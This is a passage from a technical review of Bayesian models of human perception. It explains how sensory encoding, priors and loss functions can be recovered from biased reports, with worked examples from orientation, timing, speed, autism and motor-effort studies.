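b′ is the slope of the bias, so 1 + b′ is how fast the average report rises with the stimulus. For the Gaussian observer with 60 ms of sensory noise, the average estimate rises by 0.8 ms per ms, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 48 ms. The ratio 0.8/48 equals 1/60, the reciprocal of the sensory noise, because the prior shrinks the slope and the scatter by the same factor, which cancels. In a simulation, Noel and colleagues paired one encoding with three decoders (rules for turning measurements into estimates) that had very different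 biases and spreads, and recovered the same J from each.

### Orientation at five exposure times

Hahn and colleagues tested whether encoding could be recovered from the data of an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues. Participants saw a striped patch for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 ms and then reproduced its orientation. A shorter exposure should make the measurement noisier, but there is no obvious reason for it to change which orientations people resolve best. The five recovered curves for √J should therefore have the same shape but different heights.

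The researchers fitted their full observer model separately to 1,000 trials from each exposure. All five curves were higher near vertical and horizontal than at oblique angles. After they divided each curve by its total, the five were generally consistent with one another.

The averaged curve also matched the inverse of discrimination thresholds from an earlier study. This is better evidence than the agreement across exposures, because the thresholds came from a different task, and an error in the observer model would not affect both in the same way. But the researchers had scaled the curves to the same average before comparing them, so the match confirms where people are precise but not how many degrees of noise they have.

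The same curve resembled the distribution of orientations in photographs of natural and human-made scenes. This resemblance supports the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that the senses encode the most common stimuli most precisely.

Knowing the encoding also lets researchers study how visual precision changes with viewing time. Total precision rose most between 80 and 160 ms and only slightly between 160 and 1,000 ms, far less than if people had kept accumulating information for the whole exposure. Hahn and colleagues suggest that 160 ms may be close to how long vision gathers information within a single eye fixation. The patches all had a low contrast of 18 percent, so the timing could differ for clearer images.

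These conclusions depend little on the choice of loss. When Hahn and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials and fitted them with the wrong loss, they recovered the encoding well but got the prior wrong. The encoding was also recoverable under larger noise, which can obscure the details of the prior. Recovering the prior and loss from the orientation data required analyzing several exposures together.

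### When the hand adds noise

Motor noise can reverse the order of two reports without changing the measurements. Observer A in the timing example has 60 ms of sensory noise, but motor noise raises the scatter of its reports from 48 to 60 ms. The ratio of slope to scatter is then 0.8/60 = 1/75, so an experimenter who ignored motor noise would conclude that A has 75 ms of sensory noise. Observer B produces the same reports with 75 ms of sensory noise and no motor noise.

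When the prior, the sensory noise and the motor noise are all Gaussian on the same scale, and observers know their own noise, one condition yields a slope and a variance. The slope is the weight w from the Gaussian case, which depends only on the ratio of the prior's standard deviation τ to the sensory noise σ. The variance also includes the motor noise ν:

V = w²σ² + ν²

Two observed numbers have to determine three unknowns. Replacing σ² by τ² × (1 − w) / w, which follows from the formula for w, gives

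τ² = (V − ν²) / (w × (1 − w))

Suppose the scale is the logarithm of duration, the slope is 0.8 and the variance is 0.02. With no motor noise, the prior's variance is τ² = 0.02/0.16 = 0.125, so its standard deviation is 0.35. With a motor variance of 0.01, τ² = 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Both observers would produce the same slope and variance. Motor variance cannot be negative, so even an experimenter who doesn't know its value can conclude that the standard deviation is at most 0.35 for the prior and at most 0.18 for the sensory noise.

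This seems to contradict another theorem by Hahn and colleagues, which states that symmetric motor noise and a fixed proportion of random guesses do not affect identifiability. But the theorem extends their result for two levels of sensory noise, whereas the example has only one. If the experimenter makes the stimulus harder to perceive while the prior and the motor noise stay the same, there are two more observed numbers and only one more unknown. Subtracting the variances removes the motor noise:

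V₁ − V₂ = [w₁ × (1 − w₁) − w₂ × (1 − w₂)] × τ²

If the slope falls to 0.5 in the harder condition, the observer with no motor noise has a variance of 0.031 and the other observer has 0.026, so we can now distinguish them from their reports. The subtraction fails only if the two slopes add up to one, such as 0.8 and 0.2, because the bracket is then zero.

Differences in encoding precision across stimuli can also help separate sensory noise from motor noise. For orientation, sensory scatter varies around the circle, while constant motor noise adds the same amount everywhere. In timing, the two are harder to separate this way because both grow with duration and look like constant Gaussian noise on a logarithmic scale.

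This Gaussian case on a logarithmic scale is also one of the rare exceptions to the two-level theorem, because its prior and loss cannot be fully separated at any noise level. The subtraction can still give the width of the prior.

Even where the theorem applies, it assumes that the experimenter knows the full distribution of reports. The remaining error also depends on the ratio of motor to sensory noise. Motor noise that causes no problem in principle can therefore cause considerable error in an experiment with a few hundred trials per condition.

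### Which timing experiment recovers the prior best

Acerbi and colleagues measured that harm in their simulated timing task. They started from each candidate observer's expected gap in log likelihood from a known observer, which is the number of trials times the average divergence per trial. They raised e to minus this gap to score each candidate, then used a sampling algorithm to draw about 10,000 candidates in proportion to their scores. The sample shows which observers an experimenter would find hard to rule out. This method avoids simulating many data sets from the known observer and checking which other observers fit each one, which would be too slow for models with 26 to 41 parameters.

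The true observer had sensory noise of about 10 percent of the duration and motor noise of 7 percent. It reproduced 11 equally likely durations, from 494 to 847 ms in the short range or from 847 to 1,200 ms in the long range. The researchers varied the design and compared each sampled prior with the true one. The last two columns give the probability that each design recovers the prior more accurately than the other three.

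| Design | Trials | Short range | Long range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 in each range | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| One range only | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Feedback that encourages a narrower loss | 500 in each range | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Motor noise already measured | 500 in each range | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Four equally good designs would each have a probability of 0.25. These probabilities rank the designs but don't measure their accuracy, so 0.79 does not mean that the recovered prior is right 79 percent of the time. Still, measuring motor noise gives a large advantage. Doubling the number of trials within a range helped much less, because the extra reports contained the same mixture of sensory and motor noise.

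The baseline's typical error was a prior that was too narrow. The true observer has the highest score by construction, but many observers with a different mix of sensory and motor noise score almost as well, and more of those in the sample had priors that were too narrow than too wide. In the Gaussian formula, a narrower prior goes with more motor noise.

A real experiment would gain somewhat less than the simulated one, because the simulation treated motor noise as known exactly. In timing tasks, motor noise is also hard to isolate because it includes noise from the internal clock. An experimenter could instead measure sensory noise in a discrimination task and hold it at that value when fitting the model, since in the Gaussian equations any one of the three unknowns determines the other two. Straub and colleagues simulated this approach by fixing sensory noise at its true value.

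### Weak priors or sharp senses in autism

The division of noise matters most when researchers use it to explain differences between people. In 2012, Pellicano and Burr proposed that autistic people have weaker priors, so their perception follows the incoming signal more closely. In *The role of priors in Bayesian models of perception*, Teufel, Subramaniam and Fletcher (2013) restate this as an unaltered likelihood combined with an atypical posterior. They note that Pellicano and Burr, confusingly, also speak of sensory differences. Brock replied to Pellicano and Burr in 2012 that autistic people's senses themselves might be more precise.

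Both proposals predict less bias toward the prior. *An aberrant precision account of autism* (2014) makes the point that lowering the precision of the prior gives the same posterior expectations as raising the precision of the senses. It turns to the biology of the brain to choose between them, and favors a failure to turn down sensory precision. But the equivalence covers only the average estimate. The spread of the reports differs, as in these Gaussian observers:

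| Observer | Prior SD | Sensory noise | Motor variance | Slope | SD of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.141 |
| Weaker prior | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.154 |
| Sharper senses | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.116 |
| Sharper senses, less steady hand | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.020 | 0.94 | 0.154 |

Reports vary more with a weaker prior and less with sharper senses. Motor noise can hide this difference. In the last row, the observer with sharper senses has about twice the motor variance, and so looks exactly like the one with a weaker prior.

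The rule about variability also has a limit, because the variance of the estimates, w × (1 − w) × τ², is greatest when the slope is one half. If someone relies more on the prior than on the senses, a modest improvement in the senses would make their estimates more variable. Both proposals would then predict less bias and more variability, so only the size of the change would distinguish them.

Karvelis, Seitz and colleagues (2018), in *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information*, measured both bias and variability. They analyzed data from 83 adults from the general population, who had completed a questionnaire about autistic traits. Participants watched a faint cloud of moving dots, turned a bar to show the direction of motion, and then said whether they had seen any dots. Two directions, 64 degrees apart, occurred much more often than the others,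 and participants' reports shifted toward those two.

People with more autistic traits gave less variable reports (r = −0.33). Their reports also tended to be less biased, but this relation was weak and did not survive correction for multiple tests. In the fitted observer model, more autistic traits correlated with lower sensory noise (r = −0.19) but not with the width of the prior. Karvelis and colleagues checked the method by simulating participants and recovering their parameters, and the true and recovered values had correlations of at least 0.90.

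They estimated each person's motor noise from 67 high-contrast trials, in which the dots were easy to see. This mattered because people with more autistic traits also had steadier responses (r = 0.25), and an analysis that assumed the same motor noise for everyone could have mistaken some of that steadiness for sharper senses. The method separates motor noise from sensory noise only to the extent that sensory noise was negligible on the high-contrast trials.

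Evidence that does not depend on dividing the noise also supports the finding about priors. On trials with no dots, participants sometimes reported seeing dots, usually moving in one of the two frequent directions. A weaker prior should spread these false reports over more directions. Karvelis and colleagues used three measures of how concentrated the reports were, and on each one the data favored no relation with autistic traits, by factors of about 3 to 12.

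Noel and colleagues found the opposite for the senses. They compared 17 autistic and 25 neurotypical participants, mostly adolescents, who reproduced the orientation of a patch shown for 120 ms. They used the Cramér–Rao formula to estimate Fisher information, J, at each orientation. Summing √J over all orientations gave 11.28 for the autistic group and 14.67 for the neurotypical group. Over two more blocks of 200 trials with feedback, precision rose only in the neurotypical group.

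The average size of the bias before feedback was similar in the two groups, at 6.0 and 5.6 degrees. The difference in precision came mainly from the scatter of the reports, so motor noise is an obvious alternative explanation. Noel and colleagues had tried to limit motor noise by letting participants rotate a line with buttons, without time pressure, and confirm the answer. They also simulated constant noise added after the encoding, which lowered the recovered precision and flattened its curve across orientations. But the two groups' curves had similar shapes, so late noise could explain the gap only if the autistic group's true curve favored vertical and horizontal even more strongly than natural scenes do. The researchers considered this less likely but could not rule it out.

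The two studies differ in ways that could account for the conflict. Karvelis and colleagues measured traits in the general population and used a motion task, while Noel and colleagues used an orientation task to compare diagnosed and undiagnosed people. Karvelis and colleagues also adjusted the contrast to each person's ability to detect the dots, so they compared people at similar levels of visibility, while Noel and colleagues showed everyone the same kind of patch. Noel and colleagues advise caution in comparing likelihoods across studies, because the stimulus and the task can strongly affect those likelihoods.

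The evidence on priors has moved away from the 2012 proposal. Noel and colleagues deliberately left the prior out of their method, but *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism* (2021) agrees with Karvelis and colleagues that visual priors are intact, and locates the difference in how people update them when the context changes. *Predicting emotional valence in autism* (2026), a preregistered study, reviews further experiments on touch and social trust and concludes that autistic people form priors and perceive uncertainty largely as others do, but differ in how they update these representations and turn them into behavior. Its own modeling found no group difference in the perception of steady volatility (how changeable the surroundings seem), but moderate evidence for a difference in the part of the model that produces responses. Because predicting emotions is very different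 from judging the tilt of a line, this is weaker evidence about sensory priors than about learned expectations in general.

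## Recovering the prior when the loss is known, and the loss when the prior is known

Once an experimenter has measured the sensory noise at each stimulus, the bias of the reports provides information about the prior and the loss. If the noise is small and the prior and encoding are smooth, the relation is

bias = (1/J) × (slope of the log prior) + c × (slope of 1/J)

J is the Fisher information, so 1/J is the variance of the sensory noise in the units of the stimulus. The number c depends on the loss. It is 1/4 for an observer who reports the posterior mode, 3/4 for the median and 1 for the mean, and (p + 2)/4 for Lp losses. An experimenter can solve the equation for the prior if c is known, or for c if the prior is known.

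### Where the formula comes from

The measurement is m = F(s) + noise, where the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere on the scale of u = F(s). It is easiest to find the estimate on that scale and then convert it back to stimulus units.

On the u scale, the likelihood is a Gaussian curve centered on m. The prior density becomes p(s)/F′(s), because a steep F spreads the same probability over a longer stretch of u. Over a range as narrow as the noise, the logarithm of this density is nearly a straight line with some slope k. Adding a straight line to the parabola −(u − m)²/2σ² moves its peak by σ²k and leaves its width unchanged. Dividing by F′ converts the shift into stimulus units. Since 1/J = σ²/F′², the result is

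shift = (1/J) × (log p)′ + ½ × (1/J)′

where the prime means the slope with respect to s. The second term comes from the F′ in the prior density.

The noise also causes a bias, even though the errors average to zero on the u scale. If precision falls as the stimulus grows, an upward error in the measurement corresponds to a larger change in the stimulus than a downward error of the same size, so the converted measurements are too high on average. To second order, this adds ¼ × (1/J)′ to the bias.

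The two contributions bring c to 3/4, which is the value for the posterior median, because the median of a distribution remains the median on any rising scale. The mean and the mode do not have this property. In stimulus units the posterior is skewed, with its longer tail toward stimuli that the senses resolve poorly. The mean lies ¼ × (1/J)′ from the median in the direction of that tail, and the mode lies ½ × (1/J)′ from it in the other direction. For an Lp loss, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero puts the estimate (p − 1)/4 × (1/J)′ from the median, so

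c = 3/4 + (p − 1)/4 = (p + 2)/4

The mode is an exception. It corresponds to p = −1 in this formula and not to p = 0.

Hahn and colleagues use the formula with c = 1 for squared error. *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder* (Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, 2021) derives the same case under much weaker assumptions, requiring only that many independent signals encode the stimulus, such as the responses of neurons with different preferred stimuli. For the posterior mean, the details of the encoding therefore matter only through J.

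Assumptions about the noise matter more for the posterior mode. *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability* (Morais and Pillow, 2018) adds noise directly in stimulus units and lets its size vary with the stimulus. Its result for the mode works out to c = −1/2 instead of 1/4, which reverses the direction of the second term. A researcher who assumes that people report the mode therefore also has to justify the noise model.

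### Attraction and repulsion

The first term of the formula biases estimates toward more probable stimuli, and this bias is stronger where the senses are less precise. The second term biases estimates toward stimuli that the senses encode less precisely. If people encode common stimuli most precisely, as the efficient coding hypothesis holds, the two terms have opposite signs.

Suppose J is proportional to the prior raised to a power γ. The slope of 1/J is then −γ × (1/J) × (log p)′, and the formula reduces to

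bias = (1 − cγ) × (1/J) × (log p)′

When observers report the posterior mean, their reports shift toward common stimuli if γ is below 1 and away from them if γ is above 1. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford calculated that the best encoding for estimation, under one plausible limit on precision, has γ = 2/3, while the best encoding for choosing the larger of two rewards has γ = 4/3. They suggest that this difference explains why, in an experiment by Brayanov and Smith, people's judgments of weight were biased toward expected weights in one task and away from them in another.

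A Bayesian observer can produce biases away from common stimuli, though researchers have called such biases "anti-Bayesian". Experimenters therefore can't tell from the direction of a bias where the prior is high unless they also know J and the loss.

### Turning bias into a prior

Solving the formula for the prior gives

(log p)′ = J × [bias − c × (1/J)′]

This is the slope of the log prior at one stimulus. Integrating the slope across the stimulus range and taking the exponential gives the prior up to a constant factor, which is chosen so that the prior integrates to one.

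For example, if a person's sensory noise is 10 percent of the duration, its standard deviation at 600 ms is 60 ms, so 1/J is 3,600 ms² and the slope of 1/J is 12 ms. If the log prior falls by 0.005 per ms at that point, the prior contributes 3,600 × (−0.005) = −18 ms to the bias, and the rest of the bias depends on the loss. The last column of the table shows the reverse calculation, from an observed bias of −6 ms to the slope of the log prior.

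| Loss | c | Bias if the log prior slope is −0.005 per ms | Log prior slope if the bias is −6 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mode | 1/4 | −15 ms | −0.0025 per ms |
| Absolute error (median) | 3/4 | −9 ms | −0.0042 per ms |
| Squared error (mean) | 1 | −6 ms | −0.0050 per ms |
| Fourth power of the error | 3/2 | 0 ms | −0.0067 per ms |

A person with the fourth-power loss would show no bias at 600 ms even though their prior clearly favors shorter durations. The absence of bias therefore does not imply a flat prior.

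Small noise makes the formula accurate, but it also makes the bias small relative to the error in measuring it. The bias is proportional to the variance of the noise, while the measurement error is proportional to the noise's standard deviation. Halving this standard deviation therefore means that four times as many trials are needed to estimate the slope of the log prior equally well. In the example, 400 reports at 600 ms would give a standard error of about 3 ms for the bias and 0.0008 per ms for the slope.

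Large noise blurs features of the prior that are narrower than the noise. In low-noise simulations by Hahn and colleagues, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of a prior with peaks at vertical and horizontal, if the fit assumed the correct loss.

The method can also be used for non-sensory quantities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) applies the same kind of model to how people perceive probabilities. It assumes a squared-error loss and infers both the encoding and the prior from behavior.

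### A prior for slow speeds

A low-contrast pattern usually looks slower than a high-contrast one moving at the same speed. A Bayesian explanation is that people expect slow movement and rely on that expectation more when contrast is low. In 2006 Stocker and Simoncelli used this effect to recover people's priors for speed. They asked participants which of two moving patterns looked faster, which avoids the motor noise of reproducing a speed.

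Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, describe the model and apply it to a new experiment. It treats the log prior as a straight line within any narrow range of speeds, with a slope a that can differ from one range to the next. The average perceived speed is then

v + a × σ²

where v is the true speed and σ² is the noise variance, which depends on both speed and contrast. This is the first term of the bias formula. The model leaves out the second term, which would matter if the noise changed quickly with speed.

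Two patterns look equally fast when their perceived speeds are equal. If they are close enough in speed to share the same a, the condition is

v₁ − v₂ = a × (σ₂² − σ₁²)

The slope and the noise variance appear only as a product, so matches alone cannot separate them. To an observer with a slope a of −0.5, a faint pattern moving at 4 degrees per second with a noise variance of 1 appears to move at 3.5 degrees per second. So does a clear pattern moving at 3.6 degrees per second with a variance of 0.2. An observer with a slope of −1 and half the variances, 0.5 and 0.1, would make the same match.

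These two observers differ in how consistent their choices are. If the clear pattern moves at 4.6 degrees per second, the first observer calls it faster on 82 percent of trials and the second on 90 percent. The speeds at which the patterns match determine the product of slope and noise, and the variability of choices around the match determines the noise. Stocker and Simoncelli fitted the two together. This assumes that the noise that makes people's choices vary is the same noise they allow for when they use their prior.

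Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested six people for five days, with about 2,100 trials a day. The patterns appeared for half a second at contrasts of 3, 15 or 95 percent, and the fainter of the two moved at 1, 4, 8 or 12 degrees per second. Lower contrast made the pattern look slower in almost every condition. The recovered priors generally favored slow speeds, but one person's was much shallower than another's, and two people's priors flattened at the lowest and highest speeds.

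The model fitted reasonably well, with an R² of 0.78, but it missed one pattern. At the lowest contrasts, the effect of contrast on perceived speed weakened as speed increased, while at higher contrasts it strengthened. A single prior shared by all contrasts can't produce both changes. The fit improved when the researchers let the average measurement depend on speed and contrast. In that version, some of the bias comes from the encoding instead of the prior. The accuracy of a prior recovered from bias therefore depends on the assumption that measurements are correct on average.

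Acerbi and colleagues tested whether the method works when the model is right. Their simulated observer had a prior proportional to (s² + 1)^−2.4, with the speed s in degrees per second, which makes a speed of 4 about 25 times as probable as a speed of 8. It judged patterns at two contrasts, 50 and 7.5 percent, with twice as much sensory noise at the lower one. The method recovered the exponent accurately, even when the fit did not assume that the observer knew its own noise. It also recovered a flat prior when the simulated observer had one, so the method does not create a preference for slow speeds by itself.

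This check supports the 2006 result, but to use their framework, Acerbi and colleagues converted the two-choice task into one where the observer reports a speed. They acknowledge that little was known about whether models for two-choice tasks are identifiable.

### When the prior has the wrong shape

Many studies assume a Gaussian prior because it makes the calculations easy. Manning and colleagues object that a Gaussian has only two parameters, a mean and a width, so fitting one cannot reveal the shape of a prior. They add that the distributions of stimuli in natural scenes are generally not Gaussian.

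The bias formula shows how large the resulting error can be. The log of a Gaussian prior is a parabola whose slope grows in proportion to the distance from the prior mean, so with constant noise the bias must grow in the same way. The speed prior in the simulation by Acerbi and colleagues has a heavy tail, so its log flattens at high speeds. The table compares its log slope with that of a Gaussian centered on zero and matched to it at 4 degrees per second.

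| Speed (degrees per second) | Slope of the log prior, heavy-tailed | Slope of the log prior, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.40 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −1.13 | −1.13 |
| 8 | −0.59 | −2.26 |
| 12 | −0.40 | −3.39 |

From 4 to 12 degrees per second, the true pull toward slow speeds falls by almost two-thirds, while the Gaussian prior predicts that it triples. Fitting all four speeds at once would spread the error more evenly but not remove it. If the encoding were also free to vary, the fit might compensate with a false change in sensory noise, making the estimates of both the prior and the noise wrong. A Gaussian prior also cannot have a second peak.

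Manning and colleagues propose building the prior from several Gaussians instead. Each Gaussian gives an estimate that is a weighted average of the measurement and that Gaussian's mean. The posterior mean is an average of these estimates, with more weight on components that have a high prior weight and make the measurement likely. Enough components can approximate almost any smooth prior, and the calculations are still much faster than purely numerical ones.

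Also in 2006, Liam Paninski proposed a method that does not assume the prior belongs to any family of shapes. It treats the prior probability of each small range of stimuli as a separate unknown. An optimal answer must have an expected loss no higher than that of any other answer. When the loss and likelihood are known, each comparison with another answer gives a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities, so in the simplest case a standard technique called linear programming can find the priors that satisfy them all.

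Paninski demonstrated the method with simulated judgments about coins. In a small version of such a task, a person sees one flip of an unfamiliar coin and estimates its probability of heads under squared-error loss. The experimenter sees the same flip, so no measurement is hidden. If the person says 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails, their prior for the probability of heads must have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12.

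A uniform prior from 0 to 1 has this mean and variance. So does a prior split equally between two kinds of coin, one with a 21 percent chance of heads and the other with a 79 percent chance. Answers after longer series of flips would distinguish the two priors. Removing the assumption about shape therefore doesn't guarantee a unique prior, but it shows which features of the prior the data determine and which would have come from an assumed shape.

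### Recovering the loss from skewed errors

The experimenter can identify the loss only when different losses lead to different estimates. They don't when the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, because its mean, median and mode coincide. Uneven encoding skews the posterior, so the second term of the bias formula can reveal the loss. With even encoding, the slope of 1/J is zero and c disappears from the formula.

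Körding and Wolpert (2004) had people aim at a target and imposed a skewed distribution of errors around the point they aimed at. Suppose a shot lands 1 cm to the left of the aim 80 percent of the time and 4 cm to the right the other 20 percent. The average error is zero, so someone who minimizes squared error should aim straight at the target. Someone who minimizes absolute error should aim 1 cm to the right, so that 80 percent of shots hit the target exactly and the rest miss by 5 cm.

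If the loss levels off for large errors, the best aim lies between the two. One example is an inverted Gaussian, which is nearly quadratic close to zero and almost flat far away. If its width is 3 cm, the best aim is about 0.65 cm to the right. Körding and Wolpert varied the skew and observed how people's average aim changed. They concluded that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error when errors are small, and considerably more slowly when they are large.

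This design needs no assumption about a prior over stimuli, since the researchers chose the distribution that matters. But it assumes that people had learned that distribution. Someone who underestimated how often large errors occur would also aim too far to the right, and would appear to care less about large errors than they do.

### The loss in timing tasks

Jazayeri and Shadlen (2010) had participants reproduce durations drawn evenly from a fixed range, such as 494 to 847 ms, and assumed that participants' priors were uniform over that range. A model observer who reports the posterior mean described participants' reports better than one who reports the posterior mode or one who reports the duration that makes the measurement most likely.

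With a uniform prior, an observer who reports the posterior mode behaves very differently from one who reports the mean. If the measurement is 800 ms and the noise is a constant 80 ms, the posterior is a Gaussian cut off at 847 ms, with a mode of 800 ms and a mean of 763 ms. The mean moves toward the middle of the range because the cutoff removes most of the upper tail. The small-noise formula does not capture this effect, because a uniform prior has a slope of zero inside the range and is not smooth at its edges. People's reports move gradually toward the middle, which counts against the mode.

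In a commentary on the study, Mamassian and Landy (2010) objected that other combinations of prior, likelihood and loss can produce identical behavior. For instance, an observer who reports the mode but has a Gaussian prior (mean 670 ms, standard deviation 126 ms) would also answer 763 ms. For a measurement of 600 ms, the two observers would answer 614 and 620 ms, and a slightly different prior could reduce that gap. The evidence for the posterior mean therefore depends on whether people's priors have the sharp edges of the experimenter's distribution.

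The smoothed priors that Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar reconstructed in their 2012 timing experiment had no such edges. Because the researchers did not assume the experimenter's prior, they had less information about the loss. In later simulations by Acerbi and colleagues, the width of the loss was only weakly identifiable, even when the family of loss functions was correct. Neither timing experiment is strong evidence that people minimize squared error.

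### Effort

People may also want to save effort, in which case the loss depends on the response itself as well as on the error. Straub and colleagues fitted seven loss functions to data from three published tasks. Three of the functions depended only on the size of the error, two added a penalty that grew with the square of the response, and two penalized overshooting and undershooting differently. The published results show one example participant per task, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

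In the first task, a person threw bean bags too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. The inferred prior mean was close to the true average distance of 2.15 meters under all seven losses, and the asymmetric quadratic loss fitted slightly better than the others. In the second task, a button press sent a virtual puck toward a target 1 to 5 meters away. The estimates of the prior mean were very uncertain, and the comparison of losses was inconclusive. In the third task, the person had to produce forces from 10 to 160 newtons and did so quite accurately. The inferred prior mean for this person depended greatly on the assumed loss, and absolute error with an effort cost fitted best.

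The algebra of effort shows how an accurate person can lead to such different priors. Take the loss

q × (response − s)² + (1 − q) × response²

where q is the weight on accuracy. Without any noise, the best response is q × s, so a person with q = 0.9 would produce 90 newtons for a target of 100. In the model of Straub and colleagues, which works with logarithms, the best response is proportional to

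q × μ^(1−w) × m^w

where μ is the center of the prior and w is the weight on the measurement. Effort lowers every response by the factor q, and a larger μ can offset the reduction exactly. If w is 0.8, compensating for q = 0.9 requires multiplying μ by 0.9^−5, or about 1.7. An experimenter who ignores effort could infer a prior centered on 80 newtons when the person's is centered on 135. The less someone relies on the prior, the larger this error becomes, because a weak pull has to account for the whole reduction.

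Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, extended the analysis to various published datasets. The loss that best described the data was asymmetric in every dataset, never quadratic, and in most datasets it included a cost of effort. In most tasks the inferred priors matched the actual distribution of stimuli well.

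These results, from a conference abstract, make it hard to defend squared error as a default for movement tasks. The finding about priors is less secure because, as Niehues and colleagues also report, people usually relied more on their senses than on their priors. In that situation, a small mistake about effort causes a large mistake about the prior. The researchers found that data with several levels of sensory noise can resolve this.

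### Do people adopt the experimenter's prior or loss?

Most of these studies inferred one hidden part by assuming that another was known. Straub and colleagues criticize the common practice of assuming that participants use exactly the prior and loss that the experiment defines. Participants may bring their own expectations, and their losses may include physical effort or the effort of thinking carefully.

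Whether people adopt the distribution of speeds in an experiment as their prior seems to depend on the task. Sotiropoulos and colleagues showed people the two faster speeds four times as often as the two slower ones, to see whether their preference for slow speeds would weaken. After five days, they found no consistent change. Acerbi and colleagues note that when people estimate speeds instead of comparing them, they quickly develop a prior that depends on the speeds in the experiment. An experimenter who assumed the experimental distribution in the comparison task, or a lifelong prior in the estimation task, would draw wrong conclusions about the loss.

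Losses are open to similar doubt. In the yes-or-no tasks, people responded to announced payoffs less than they should have. People in a timing task can learn from error feedback how far off they were, but not how much worse a 100 ms miss is than a 50 ms miss. Even if the experimenter paid them by squared error, their loss would still include effort and personal standards of accuracy.

A small error in the assumed prior can greatly change the inferred loss. In the 600 ms example, a bias of −6 ms and a log prior slope of −0.005 per ms give c = (−6 + 18)/12 = 1, which is squared error. If the person has instead learned a smoother prior with a slope of −0.004 per ms, the same bias gives c = (−6 + 14.4)/12 = 0.7, and the exponent p is 0.8 instead of 2. This is close to absolute error, so a 20 percent difference in slope is enough to confuse the two most common losses in the literature.

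## When prior and loss are both unknown

An experimenter who assumes neither the prior nor the loss has to infer both from the same reports. If the loss depends only on the size of the error, errors matter equally for every stimulus, so differences in importance can't exactly offset a change in the prior. But changing the exponent of an Lp loss can still offset a change in the prior's shape, as long as the senses resolve some stimuli better than others.

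### Exchanging the exponent for the prior

Take two observers with the same encoding, and so the same J. They have different priors and different exponents, p₁ and p₂. With c = (p + 2)/4, the bias formula for small noise gives the first observer a bias of

(1/J) × (log prior₁)′ + (p₁ + 2)/4 × (1/J)′

and the second observer the same expression with prior₂ and p₂. Setting the two biases equal and multiplying by J leads to

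(log prior₂)′ − (log prior₁)′ = (p₁ − p₂)/4 × J × (1/J)′

The product J × (1/J)′ equals −(log J)′, so the right side is (p₂ − p₁)/4 × (log J)′. Integrating both sides and taking the exponential gives

prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Wei and Hahn (2024) had already reported in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* that prior and loss can be systematically confounded. Hahn and colleagues proved this formula for observers with a single small level of sensory noise. The posterior mode again counts as p = −1.

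These two observers' reports have the same spread as well as the same average, apart from differences that become negligible as the noise shrinks. When noise is small, the prior and the loss affect an estimate only by shifting it away from the measurement, and both observers make the same shift for any given measurement.

The exchange between belief and importance allowed any positive function φ, but here the experimenter can only multiply the prior by a power of J. Normalizing the prior removes any constant factor, so the relative precision at different stimuli is enough to calculate the whole family. A researcher who has published a prior fitted under squared error could therefore convert it to another exponent without refitting the data.

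### Five explanations of one bias

Suppose J is four times as high at vertical as at oblique orientations, so the sensory noise is half as large at vertical, and log J rises steadily over the 45 degrees from oblique to vertical. The true observer has a flat prior and minimizes squared error. The table gives the two terms of the bias at an orientation in between, where the noise has a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Positive numbers are shifts toward vertical.

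| Assumed loss | p in the formula | Prior at vertical ÷ prior at oblique | Shift from the prior | Shift from encoding and loss | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mode | −1 | 0.35 | −0.37° | −0.12° | −0.49° |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.71 | −0.12° | −0.37° | −0.49° |
| Squared error (true) | 2 | 1 | 0° | −0.49° | −0.49° |
| Fourth power | 4 | 2 | +0.25° | −0.74° | −0.49° |
| Eighth power | 8 | 8 | +0.74° | −1.23° | −0.49° |

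A higher exponent in the loss function penalizes large errors more heavily, so it moves the estimate further into the posterior's longer tail, which here extends toward oblique orientations. An observer with a higher exponent therefore needs a stronger expectation of vertical to give the same reports.

Only a researcher who assumes squared error would correctly conclude that this person expects all orientations equally. One who assumes that people report the posterior mode would conclude that the person expects oblique lines almost three times as often as vertical ones, which would be puzzling in someone who lives among buildings and trees. Assuming absolute error would suggest a mild expectation of oblique lines. Assuming that loss grows as the eighth power of the error would suggest that the person expects vertical lines eight times as often as oblique ones, which the researcher might describe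 as a strong expectation formed over a lifetime.

The fourth power leads to the most tempting mistake because its result fits one version of the efficient coding hypothesis, in which √J should be proportional to how common each stimulus is. In this example, √J and the prior recovered under the fourth power are both twice as high at vertical. The researcher would report that the person's expectations match their encoding exactly, although the person has no such expectations.

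Morais and Pillow found an earlier sign of this ambiguity. Previous work had derived a law in which bias is proportional to the slope of the squared discrimination threshold, using an efficient code of one particular kind. They showed that the same law arises whenever J is proportional to any power γ of the prior. In the notation used here, the law is

bias = (c − 1/γ) × (1/J)′

An experimenter who confirms the law learns the value of c − 1/γ, which depends on both the loss and the relation between prior and encoding. Different combinations can give the same value. For example, squared error (c = 1) with a flat prior (1/γ = 0) gives 1, as does fourth-power error (c = 3/2) with J proportional to the square of the prior (1/γ = 1/2).

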